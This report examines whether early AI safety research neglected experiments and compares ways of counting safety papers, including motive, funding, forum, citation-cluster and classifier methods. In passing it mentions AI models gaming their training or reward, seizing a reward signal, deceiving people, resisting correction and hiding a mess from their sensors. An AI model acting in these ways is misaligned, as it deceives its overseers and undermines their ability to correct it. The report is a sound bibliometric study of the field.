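# Classifying early AI safety research: what counts as safety work, and what counts as theoretical or empirical

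## The claim that early AI safety research neglected experiments

AI safety research is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It became a field with its own organisations, funders and research agendas during the 2010s. Many of the people who built it worried above all about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably grave and permanent loss. People often say that AI safety researchers from about 2014 to 2019 wrote proofs and essays about imagined future machines and did too little empirical work on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. This report calls that criticism the neglect claim.

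Outsiders and many insiders say that early AI safety research neglected experiments, which is probably why the claim passes for common knowledge. They have mostly made it in comment threads, interviews and talks, based on memory and general impression. Whether it is true depends on which papers one counts as safety research and how one classifies papers that contain both proofs and experiments. People who repeat the claim rarely state their criteria for either.

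### The exchange under Cotra's post

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the essay "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover". In it, she told empirically minded readers that she found it hard to name a simple, realistic experiment that would change her mind much in the near term. She thought the models of the day lacked the creativity and self-awareness to "play the training game", meaning to work out what their trainers reward and behave well for that reason alone.

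One commenter thought this passage reflected a problem with the whole field. Machine learning relies on experimental results, the commenter wrote, whereas the safety movement was "dominated so totally by theory" that its practitioners denied they could learn anything from experiments until it was too late. The commenter suggested several demonstrations. One was to show a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, corrupting its own memory to get the reward while ignoring its task. Another was to test whether language models could learn to deceive people hired online.

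Cotra accepted less of this than her later remarks in the same thread might suggest. The experiment she could not name was one that would change her view of whether the danger exists and that people who disagreed with her would also accept as a fair test. She thought there were plenty of experiments that take the danger as given and try to reduce it, and she listed several kinds. She also wrote that the vast majority of the technical work still needed to prevent an AI takeover is empirical, whether measured by hours worked or by the credit each kind of work will deserve. She was sceptical of most of the theoretical research she had seen on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Her main exception was the work of the Alignment Research Center, which she noted her husband had founded.

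Cotra complained that too few of the experiments were good, so her complaint supports the neglect claim less than it may seem to. Many of the people running the experiments did not share her view of the problem and worked on difficulties she considered peripheral. The available systems were also much weaker than the ones she feared.

Another participant in the thread defended the theoretical work. This person agreed that most work on the problem had been theoretical, but credited it with establishing that there was a problem at all, and said that the "empirical" alignment research of the previous five years had mainly made AI systems more capable. Someone then asked whether any cautious people had tried empirical alignment research before Redwood Research and Conjecture, two organisations that started work in the early 2020s. Someone answered by naming Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike, Paul Christiano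 and Rohin Shah, but guessed that the sceptic would not accept them as counterexamples. The sceptic then said they had got little out of Irving's or Leike's work.

Nobody in the thread disputed that the experiments had taken place. The argument got stuck on whether to count them, and one side did not because it thought they had not helped.

### What 17 researchers told McLean

The best collection of insider opinion comes from Euan McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, who interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. One question asked what big mistakes the community had made. Nine respondents named an overreliance on theoretical argument, more than named any other mistake. (Insularity came next, with eight.)

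The nine were talking about the arguments for believing in AI risk, chiefly those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the subject, and of the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, so their remarks should not be counted as nine endorsements of the neglect claim. Alex Turner, for example, discussed Bostrom's warning against using reinforcement learning to align a powerful AI. Bostrom had argued that such training produces a system that seeks reward for its own sake and will seize control of the reward signal. Turner replied that some trained systems may behave this way, but that reinforcement learning does not inherently produce this behavior, and that people had trusted long chains of such reasoning without looking for ways to test them.

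Only four respondents applied the complaint to the research itself, and they mostly meant past research. People were happier with the amount of empirical work being done by the time of the interviews. Two people criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded, for relying on idealised models of agency such as AIXI. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings before it acts, which no real computer could do. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that past theory-only projects had not worked well and expected the current ones not to work well either.

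The relevant figure for early research is therefore four out of 17, and even that should be read with care. McLean chose people partly for diversity of opinion and partly because they were senior and easy to reach. McLean also warned that the number of respondents who raised a theme doesn't show what the others thought, since not every theme came up in every interview. A more serious gap is that nobody from MIRI took part. McLean approached some of its staff, but none were available, and McLean called their absence especially problematic because so many respondents criticised the organisation.

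Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI earlier in his career, defended its very theoretical work. He said there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on then, so theory was the best anyone could do. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical. He thus accepted the critics' claim that there was little experimental work, but did not think researchers were to blame for it.

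### Too much theory, or too little of anything?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a somewhat different complaint. His blog post *Reform AI Alignment* compared alignment to a religion with an "Orthodox" branch, typified by Yudkowsky and MIRI, and a newer "Reform" branch. In slides for a talk of the same name, Aaronson (2023) argued more bluntly that a science generally needs empirical data or a clear mathematical theory to make progress, because it needs something outside the researcher that can show the researcher to be wrong, and that alignment had neither until very recently.

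Aaronson's criticism is different from the one in Cotra's comment section. If he is right, much of what people call the field's "theory" was informal argument, and early safety research had few theorems as well as few experiments. Someone who classifies every non-experimental paper as "theory" cannot distinguish his criticism from the usual one.

In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Richard Ngo, who joined the AI company DeepMind in 2018 and later moved to OpenAI, credited the safety movement with concentrating on technical problems. But he remarked that its members had typically been more interested in decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and abstract models of agents than in machine learning. Several years later, in *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on the field, Ngo (2026) complains instead that alignment researchers gave up the search for deep scientific concepts and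 settled for engineering. He still concedes that early members of the community treated informal, abstract arguments about risk as far more decisive than they were.

### The agenda of 2014 and "Concrete Problems"

Two documents represent opposite ends of early AI safety research. One is a technical research agenda that Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI wrote in 2014, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". MIRI later renamed it after the work it called for, agent foundations, which is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised rational agents, intended as a basis for safe AI. Its questions include how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has neither proved nor refuted, on what grounds an AI system could trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and how to design an agent with no incentive to resist correction.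 A researcher can work on any of these for years without training a model.

MIRI chose to work like this deliberately, whether or not it was a good bet. In *Pragmatism and Pessimization*, the second essay of his retrospective, Ngo (2026) recalls that in 2015 Soares described the guiding question as what we would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. For instance, if nobody could write down a safe program even with unlimited computing power, the obstacle would be our lack of understanding, and we would not expect experiments on the small systems of 2015 to remove it.

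"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (June 2016) described five research problems and suggested experiments for each. Its six authors, with Dario Amodei listed first, came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they stated that they had looked for problems ready for immediate experiment. The problems concerned accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of real AI systems. The running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid it, or try out a new mopping technique on an electrical socket. If its reward depended on seeing no mess, it might also learn to hide a mess from its own sensors.

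Ngo sees this paper as an early step in the field's partial shift towards a more pragmatic and empirical approach. He places the shift around the founding of OpenAI at the end of 2015, and gives most of the intellectual credit for it to Christiano, who argued that researchers should prepare for "prosaic" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can, and prosaic AGI would come from extending known methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If AGI might arrive that way, then experiments on existing methods are experiments on earlier versions of the methods behind it. Christiano, Irving, Leike and Amodei were soon training systems on human judgements of the systems' behaviour, starting with simple behaviours in toy environments.

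Ngo's dating counts against the usual claim of neglect, which covers 2014 to 2019, because on his account the turn towards experiments began within the first two or three years of that period. A claim about 2014 alone would be far easier to defend. His essays do not give the numbers needed to tell how far the turn had gone by 2019. They are a participant's history, written by someone who now favours agent foundations and is arguing against what replaced it.

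### How "AI safety" came to mean more

"Concrete Problems" also changed who could call their work AI safety. David Krueger (2026), a long-standing member of the community worried about extinction, writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make their concern about extinction respectable by making it part of a broader one that also covered problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing, and he gives "Concrete Problems" as his example.

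Broadening the term "AI safety" partly worked. When Krueger joined the British government's AI safety institute as a founding research director, his fellow research director Yarin Gal was happy to be an AI safety researcher but did not call himself an "AI *existential* safety" researcher. People worried about extinction had by then started promoting that longer phrase to undo the broadening, which had looked useful a few years before. The word "alignment" has a related history. Krueger says in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that people coined it for the hard technical core of the extinction problem, which is how to build a system one could safely delegate to and trust.

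*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* gives a less friendly account, in which the people worried about extinction were the first to call themselves AI safety advocates, and other factions with smaller concerns soon co-opted the name. The two accounts differ over who widened the term, and this matters to anyone drawing up a list of papers. If insiders widened it on purpose, then a 2017 paper on crash-proof driving software is safety research because the field chose to include such work. If others took the name, the narrow sense has the better claim to being the original one. I would not expect a search for the phrase "AI safety" to settle the question. Krueger quotes his own 2021 thesis, which said that this had until recently been the most common term for technical work on existential risk, well after the term had supposedly widened.

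The wide sense matters because it includes, wholly or partly, several research areas with large literatures. Work on adversarial examples deals with inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. Interpretability researchers try to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a model is computing and why it gives a particular output. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether automated decisions treat groups of people equitably, and how to correct them where they do not. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification for every input in a stated range. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints to reinforcement learning so that a system avoids doing damage, both while it learns and afterwards. Many people who published in these areas between 2014 and 2019 had no particular interest in extinction.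 The reply in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, that outsiders did much of the work, depends on counting their papers as safety work.

### What a test of the claim has to settle

Assessing the claim requires first deciding which papers count as safety research. A paper could be classified by its authors' motives, its topic, the harm it is meant to reduce, or how much its results help. A 2015 experimental paper on adversarial examples whose authors never considered extinction would count by topic but not by motive. The sceptic in Cotra's thread judged papers by how much they helped, and so could exclude experiments even when their authors were clearly worried about AI risk.

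Each paper then needs a type. It is theoretical if its main claim rests on proof or argument, empirical if its main claim rests on experiments or observations, and mixed if it supports its claims with both formal results and experiments. These definitions can be hard to apply. Participants in the 2022 thread disagreed even about *Superintelligence*. One counted it as theoretical work, while Cotra thought it was largely a matter of semantics whether to call such writing theoretical research or advocacy for a problem. Excluding it would remove the field's most famous book from the theoretical side and leave that side looking more mathematical.

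Papers are the obvious unit to count and the easiest to collect, but Cotra's comparison used hours of work and shares of credit, which may not track the number of papers. McLean reports that much AI safety research appears only as posts on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. If those posts lean towards argument, as seems likely, a list of conference papers will make the field look more experimental than it was. Cotra also complained in her interview with McLean that MIRI and others had kept too many of their results secret, and outsiders cannot classify those results.

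The claim also needs a standard for what counts as neglect. A small share of experiments in 2015 could mean that researchers undervalued them or, as Hubinger said, that there was not yet much worth experimenting on.

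## Counting papers by the motive of their authors

The motive rule counts a paper as AI safety research if its authors wrote it out of concern about risks from advanced AI. The rule suits the neglect claim, because people who make that claim are criticising those who worried about advanced AI for how they spent their time. But authors seldom explain their motives in technical papers, so a rater usually has to guess from where they worked, who paid them or where they published.

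*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, by Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel (2020), applies the rule most fully. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors assess the organisations working on TAI safety, and to give later reviewers of the field a list to start from. Neither had technical expertise in the area, and Riedel called the database a personal side project, which explains much about its rules.

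### Riedel and Deibel's test

Riedel and Deibel include a paper only if it substantively informs the problem of getting good outcomes from transformative AI (TAI) and concern about that problem directly motivated its contents. The paper need not mention TAI. The rater considers whether someone would probably have written the paper in a world without any concern about TAI safety. If so, Riedel and Deibel exclude it.

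A paper must also have real content about safety, not only about making AI more capable. Papers on the foundations of decision theory for AGI generally meet this requirement, but papers on the safety of autonomous vehicles generally don't. The intended readers must be researchers, which excludes popular books, but *Superintelligence* counts because it has substantial research content. Papers that merely try to recruit people to the field don't count. Papers have to meet only a very low standard of quality and don't need peer review, but a blog post must have become notable in the community.

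Riedel and Deibel ask about motive largely to keep the work manageable, because they thought far too many papers were merely relevant to safety. Including every relevant paper would have brought in the whole literature on adversarial examples, a topic they said people study for capabilities and near-term safety. Requiring an explicit mention of TAI would also have kept the list short, but it would have penalised authors who leave the subject out for the sake of appearances. Riedel later added that they wanted to find and support researchers at institutions where such a mention would seem too weird. They admitted that judging motive is "inherently subjective".

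What motivated a paper and whether someone would have written it anyway are separate questions. Suppose a researcher who fears extinction from AI trains image classifiers to cope with corrupted photographs, while three groups without that fear are about to publish the same result. Concern about AI motivated the paper, but Riedel and Deibel's test excludes it because the result would have appeared anyway. Now suppose a professor writes a paper only because a donor worried about TAI paid for it. The paper passes the counterfactual test because it would not exist without the donor's concern, even though the professor has no interest in TAI.

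The authors' motives matter more for testing the neglect claim than whether someone else would have done the work anyway. A worried researcher who ran experiments was not neglecting experiments, even if others were about to run the same ones.

### What the database covers

Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage only of conventionally formatted research (articles, books, white papers and manuscripts) that 17 safety organisations produced from 2016 to 2020. This core has about 360 items. Coverage is patchy for the other 570 or so, which are older, less formal or from elsewhere.

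For 2019 they list 73 technical papers from the safety organisations and 92 from all organisations. For 2020 they list 50 and 82, a fall they could not explain. With web posts included, the count instead rises from 125 to 161, although they warn that they selected posts haphazardly and that a typical post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper.

These numbers fit the period of the neglect claim badly. Riedel and Deibel exclude everything before 2016, so they cannot say much about the two years when MIRI's mathematical agenda had the least competition. They also date a published article by its publication rather than by its first preprint. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, was available by 2017 but counts as a 2020 paper. Taking the database's dates at face value therefore undercounts theory from before 2020. MIRI had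 also stopped publishing its research by default.

A more basic limitation is that Riedel and Deibel do not separate theory from experiment. They divide the papers into "technical safety", which concerns the design and understanding of TAI systems, and "meta safety", which covers forecasting, governance, policy and the like. The technical category includes robustness, agent foundations, logical uncertainty, and philosophy that bears directly on design, such as work on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice. The 92 technical papers of 2019 could therefore be nearly any mix of proofs and experiments, and someone would have to read and sort them to find out.

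### Affiliation

Riedel and Deibel found papers mainly by asking safety organisations what they had produced and by going through the references of review articles. They linked a paper to an organisation if an author listed it as an affiliation or acknowledged its funding, with a few corrections from the organisations. Affiliation strongly affected which papers they looked at, though it was not supposed to determine which ones they included.

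Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, complained about this in the comments on the post the day it appeared. The database included AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, but left out a paper that introduced a benchmark of common image corruptions. Dan Hendrycks was first author of both, they came out in the same year, and the missing paper had four times as many citations. Steinhardt said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. He thought raters who try to judge motivation may end up relying on branding, and that this particularly hurts junior PhD students.

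Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations, not large ones, and that if anything it favoured small ones, since they tended to answer emails. Riedel also said that Hendrycks's papers were very borderline and that AugMix should probably not have been included, because it would have appeared even if nobody had worked on TAI safety. Steinhardt thought this was too strict. He agreed that similar papers would probably have come out within three years, but said that it seemed unreasonable to require a paper to be irreplaceable, and that most of the included papers from DeepMind and from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) would fail the same test. When he pointed out that excluding certain academic papers would mean excluding about half of the DeepMind papers, which were similar, Riedel was willing to drop most of them.

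This would make the database more consistent but also make the field look more theoretical. Mainstream machine learning researchers had their own reasons to study robustness, so for nearly any robustness experiment one can argue that someone else would have run it. Few people outside the safety community had a reason to ask how an agent could trust a more intelligent successor. The "written anyway" test is therefore much harder for experiments to pass than for work on agent foundations. If a critic applies it strictly and finds few experiments, that is partly a result of the test.

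Later in the exchange, Riedel explained that "motivation" had a technical sense. The question was whether a topic was unusually likely, compared with all possible topics, to lead to TAI safety results, regardless of the authors' altruism. This makes the rule easier to defend, but it is no longer really a motive rule, because the rater has to forecast how useful a line of research will be.

Steinhardt then imagined MIRI researchers working on verification without attracting much interest from academics. He guessed that their papers would reliably be included, although successful academic work on the same subject was not. Riedel thought this possible, partly because MIRI would explain the connection to TAI, and admitted that such an explanation could mislead a non-expert into seeing a stronger connection than there was. Given two such papers, one from MIRI and one from academia, Riedel would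 exclude both.

Counting by affiliation can also miss work that a safety organisation paid for. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports other groups' research, does not require authors to acknowledge its help, so the papers under its name reflect only part of its work.

Some labels are odd under any sense of motivation. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for language models, includes a sample of labelled items from the database as the data set *tai safety research*. One item with the safety label is a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom that estimates how often events such as the decay of the vacuum destroy planets. Its abstract does not mention AI. Bostrom's name may have helped the paper get the label, but a famous name was clearly not enough, because a reinforcement learning paper co-written by Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor affiliated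 with CHAI, is labelled "not TAI safety research".

### Funding

A grant from a donor worried about AI looks like better evidence, since the donor chose the project for its bearing on safety. The obvious case is the 2015 grant competition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which gives Open Philanthropy's rationale, described the competition as the first set of grants explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

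The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), required every applicant to explain why their project was "topical", meaning that it aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial instead of more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to greatly exceed its abilities at the time, but near-term work could qualify as a first step. FLI wanted to fund research that would "otherwise go unperformed", which is close to the counterfactual that Riedel and Deibel adopted five years later.

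*$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes the projects of the 37 teams FLI selected from nearly 300 applicants, and the summaries show how wide a range of work a single funder can support. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI proposed toy models of agents that do not resist correction. Ramana Kumar wanted to implement agents that reason about whether a modified version of themselves would be safe. Seth Baum planned to model the steps by which people might build superintelligence. A rater can identify the concern behind these three projects without knowing who funded them.

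Other winners are harder to place. Stefano Ermon proposed probabilistic reasoning methods with accuracy guarantees, for uses such as self-driving cars. André Platzer proposed to extend KeYmaera, a verification tool that had already been used on an aircraft collision avoidance system, to systems that use more AI. Fuxin Li wanted to study how image-recognition networks train and when they fail, partly so that training would take less manual tuning. None of the three summaries mentions superintelligence or human extinction. A rater who infers motive from the funder will still assign Li's papers the same motive as Fallenstein's.

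Open Philanthropy reviewed the grants after a year and a half. It had become more worried about proposals that "nominally" addressed safety while the researchers continued work they would have done anyway. It judged nine projects promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition, and another four seemed especially good for the growth of the field. It had low confidence in these judgements. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and Open Philanthropy thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects regardless.

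Those eight show that "would have happened anyway" can mean two things. Open Philanthropy was asking what would have happened without the grant, whereas Riedel and Deibel ask what would have happened without concern about TAI. People who already cared about AI risk might well have carried on without FLI's money, and their concern is a reason to count their papers under the motive rule. If an academic would have carried on unfunded because the project was the next step in an existing programme, that is a reason to exclude the paper.

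By the time of the review, FLI had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from the competition. That is a large number compared with the 73 technical papers that Riedel and Deibel found from all 17 organisations in 2019, even if some of the 43 were not technical. Nobody can use Open Philanthropy's review to decide which of the 43 to keep, because it mostly avoided naming projects to protect researchers' reputations.

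Relying on the funder also makes the count depend on how the grant competition was run. Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the winners of FLI's grants. It suspected that small budgets and a demanding application had led some applicants from leading institutions to withdraw strong proposals. Counting those grants would thus understate interest in experiments on modern systems, for reasons that have little to do with researchers' views on safety.

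### The forum

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, built a much larger collection. Their main analysis used 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv preprints. They included every forum post except those tagged as events. For the preprints, they started from Riedel and Deibel's bibliography, added papers from two other lists, a newsletter and their own searches, and removed whatever was "not about AI alignment research".

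Posting on the forum is probably the most accurate of the three signs of motive, in the sense that few people would post there without some interest in AI risk, but relying on it tends to leave out applied research. Kirchner and colleagues converted each title and abstract (or the opening paragraphs of a post) into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used an algorithm to group similar texts into five clusters. They found that what they call theoretical research, on the foundations of alignment, on human values and on governance, tends to appear on the forum, while applied research tends to appear on arXiv. Counting only forum posts as motivated work therefore almost guarantees that the field will look theoretical. Posts make up three quarters of the collection, and a few people wrote a great many of them. Stuart Armstrong alone has 154 items in the foundations cluster.

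Most of these posts were also written too late to be evidence about early safety research. The forum opened in 2018, and the collection runs to March 2022. The yearly number of articles rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400.

Among the preprints, the most prolific author in the cluster that Kirchner and colleagues call "agent alignment" is Sergey Levine, with 55 papers, against 23 for Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI. Levine is a Berkeley professor known mainly for teaching robots to learn, and worry about advanced AI probably doesn't explain most of those papers. Some may have been included because of affiliation. Anyone reusing Riedel and Deibel's library also needs to check the tags, because it includes papers they rejected, tagged "NotSafety", and borderline ones, tagged "AmbiguousSafety".

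Kirchner and colleagues then trained a classifier to distinguish their alignment preprints from other papers that those preprints cited. Given one of each, it ranked the alignment paper higher about three-quarters of the time. They ran it over the AI section of arXiv and added the 4,621 papers that scored above a cutoff, more than six times the number they had started with. The classifier used only titles and abstracts, so it could learn which topics and phrases were typical of alignment papers, but not why anyone wrote them. Although the collection began with papers selected by motive, most of its preprints were therefore selected by topic.

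### Hidden, shared, feigned and absent motives

Better proxies would help, but some papers would be difficult to classify even for a rater who knew a lot about their authors. A doctoral student in 2016 might work on learning human preferences because of *Superintelligence*, but have a supervisor who finds the subject embarrassing. The student might then write an introduction about household robots and never mention advanced AI. Riedel and Deibel can reply that they wrote their rule with such people in mind, and that an organisation's involvement can count as evidence of a paper's motive even if the paper doesn't mention TAI. This works well for staff at a known organisation but poorly for a student working alone. Riedel tried not to penalise papers for silence about TAI, but acknowledged having limited means of doing so. Hidden motives probably make the motive rule undercount experiments,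 because a preference-learning experiment can pass as ordinary machine learning more easily than an essay on superintelligence can.

Papers by teams are hard to classify under this rule because their authors can have different motives. Kirchner and colleagues' collection includes a 2021 paper by OpenAI researchers on language models that write code. It has so many authors that there is no reason to expect them to share a motive. A defender of the rule can answer that Riedel and Deibel ask what motivated a paper's contents, not what each author believed, so a paper counts as safety work if the members worried about safety proposed the project or if it would have failed without them. This is sensible in principle, but outsiders rarely know who proposed what. Riedel and Deibel divide credit for a joint paper equally among the organisations involved, but they admit that the real contributions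 were unlikely to be equal, and dividing motives equally would be even more arbitrary.

The "written anyway" question is most useful when researchers profess concern to please a funder. A rater can compare the funded papers with what the same person published before the grant, and discard those that merely continue the earlier work. FLI asked finalists how their project fitted into their present research programme. The answers would be excellent evidence, but only summaries and abstracts are public. The comparison can also mislead, because continuing old work and redirecting it can look much the same in a list of publications. Platzer's project, for example, built on an existing tool, but the grant may be the reason for turning that tool towards AI.

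Finally, people sometimes make safety findings without looking for them. In 1981 and 1982 Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which searched for useful rules of thumb, won the US championship of a space-fleet game by exploiting a loophole in the rules. This is an early example of what safety researchers now call specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose. Lenat was studying how programs could discover new rules of thumb, so the motive rule excludes his work. It also excludes a lot of later work that people have called unintentional safety research, including the first papers on adversarial examples.

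Steinhardt wanted those adversarial examples papers included because productive lines of research grew out of them. Riedel agreed that an ideal database would let a paper's importance make up for a less direct connection to TAI, but felt unable to judge importance. A better reason to leave the papers out is that the neglect claim is about what worried people chose to do, so accidental discoveries by other people don't rebut it. How much such discoveries help would matter under a rule based on usefulness.

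Even so, a critic who uses the motive rule should consider the papers it excludes. If outsiders were already running the obvious experiments, a small group of worried researchers may have had good reason to work on questions that nobody else was studying.

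## Counting papers by their subject

The subject rule counts a paper as AI safety research if its topic is on a list of safety topics. Raters don't have to guess at the authors' motives, because the rule ignores them. Hendrycks's two papers on the robustness of image classifiers, only one of which is in Riedel and Deibel's database, would get the same label because they share a topic. Computers can also apply the rule to far more papers than any person could read.

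Counting papers by subject requires a list of subjects that qualify as safety, and there is no agreed list. Three large counts from the 2020s show how much the total depends on the list used. For 2019, one implies several thousand safety papers and another includes nine.

### Clusters of papers that cite one another

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of scientific research from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The map groups papers into clusters based on how they cite one another. Toner and Acharya looked for three kinds of technical research on avoiding unintended behaviour: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness research deals with systems that work well in general but fail in unusual conditions or under attack. In reward learning, a system learns what its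 goal should be, usually from people's behaviour or feedback, instead of receiving a fixed goal from a programmer.

The search terms came from three documents: a 2018 blog post by DeepMind researchers, Open Philanthropy's list of example topics for its AI fellowship, and a 2018 review of the literature on AGI safety. All three were by people who took advanced AI seriously as a safety problem. Counting papers by subject can therefore include thousands of papers from outside the field even though people within it chose the subjects.

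The terms included "adversarial example", "safe exploration", "inverse reinforcement learning" and "corrigibility" (an AI system's willingness to accept correction), along with a few general ones, such as "superintelligence" and "AI alignment". Toner and Acharya left out "distributional shift", a mismatch between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use, because people use the phrase throughout machine learning. Nothing on the list corresponds to decision theory or logical uncertainty, which were central to MIRI's agenda.

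They kept a cluster if at least 5% of its papers contained one of the terms and at least half of its papers were about AI. That left 42 clusters. They then read 20 to 30 titles from each and removed clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction and electronic health records, which left 13. Finally, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13, estimated the share of relevant papers, and removed every cluster below 40%. Eight clusters remained, containing 15,197 papers.

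| Subject | What the cluster mostly contains | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, tampering with training data, some cybersecurity | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models easier to understand, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
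| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring rewards from behaviour, learning from human feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The robustness cluster has 6,154 papers, interpretability has 5,004 and reward learning has 4,039. The estimated share of relevant papers in each cluster has a margin of about ten percentage points either way. Two clusters have two figures because Toner and Acharya give one in their main text and another in their appendix. Multiplying each cluster's size by its share gives roughly 12,400 to 12,700 relevant papers, depending on the figure used for reward learning.

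Adversarial examples dominate the robustness total, and the largest cluster on that topic makes up 29% of the whole count. Removing the topic from the list makes the field much smaller. The robustness clusters contain almost nothing from before 2014. They grew slowly from about 2015 and quickly from about 2017, so a good part of this literature dates from the years that the neglect claim covers.

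Toner and Acharya called reward learning a more awkward fit for "AI safety" than the other two subjects. They thought that much of the work had other motives, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. All three reward learning clusters belong to research on how people and robots interact. The most cited work in them is a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations, followed by papers from 2004 and 2000 on inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes behaviour and infers what reward could explain it. Toner and Acharya were especially unsure about imitation learning, where a robot copies what it has seen, but they kept it, and it accounts for most of the largest cluster.

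They also warned that some relevant work would be missing. Papers on reward learning with deep reinforcement learning might be in a cluster about ordinary deep reinforcement learning, which they would not have counted. Christiano, Leike and Amodei were doing this kind of work, so the count could include thousands of robotics papers but omit some of the best-known experiments by people worried about AI.

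The most interesting omission is a ninth cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI. About 41% of it seemed relevant, just above the 40% cutoff, but it failed an earlier test because fewer than half of its papers counted as AI papers. Toner and Acharya describe it in an appendix and leave it out of the total. Its four most cited works include both *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". (The most cited of all is Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*.)

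This count of AI safety research thus leaves out two of the field's most prominent early works. The test that removed them was a sensible way to exclude clusters that had little to do with AI, but it is more likely to exclude philosophical writing about AI than experiments, since philosophical papers are less likely to look like AI papers. Restoring the cluster would add only about 520 relevant papers, or 4% of the new total. That would hardly change the size of the field, but it could change the count of theoretical papers considerably.

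### A classifier for English-language AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of CSET, wanted figures for the whole field. Its staff wrote their own definition, which covers research on making AI systems perform their intended functions well in real-world use, with as few harmful side effects as possible.

ETO's classification depends heavily on what counts as a system's intended function. Designers often don't say what they intend, so ETO assumes they don't want their systems to do things a reasonable outsider would condemn. By this standard, a credit-scoring program that illegally discriminates by race fails at its intended function, so a paper on how to prevent this is a safety paper. ETO also includes explainability, robustness, alignment, testing in deployment, and some topics that few of Cotra's commenters would have thought of, such as training users, but it excludes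 most research on protecting privacy in machine learning.

ETO also gives rules of thumb for what to leave out, and several of them work against theory:

- Research agendas do not ordinarily count.
- A paper is less likely to count if its main contribution is to reframe a problem, pose questions for future research or do something "similarly abstract".
- The subject must bear "directly and proximately" on making AI systems work safely in the real world.
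- If a paper's argument or its relevance to AI is unclear, the rater should assume that it does not count.

ETO uses an example from ethics to illustrate its directness requirement. A paper on how to make AI systems follow utilitarian values would probably pass, but a paper arguing that utilitarianism is the better moral theory, and that AI developers should therefore favour it, would probably fail. By the same reasoning, a paper on how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements would probably fail, although MIRI thought the problem was fundamental to safety.

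The bias is against foundational and speculative work more than against mathematics. A proof that a neural network will behave correctly on a given range of inputs has a good chance of qualifying, because verification is on the list. Analytic commentary and reviews count as research. One rule works against experiments, since ETO says that papers that stress benchmark gains as evidence of their value are less likely to qualify. The ban on agendas affects both theoretical and empirical work, because it excludes MIRI's 2014 agenda and, on a strict reading, "Concrete Problems" as well.

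Still, agent foundations could lose the most papers under this definition. If someone sorted the papers that met it by type and found few theoretical ones, the definition would partly explain that result. The "written anyway" test has the opposite bias, toward theoretical papers.

To apply the definition to a large number of papers, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as safety research or not. According to ETO's *Documentation*, other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 simple rules, most based on particular words or publication dates, to provisionally label a larger set of articles, and trained a statistical model on those provisional labels.

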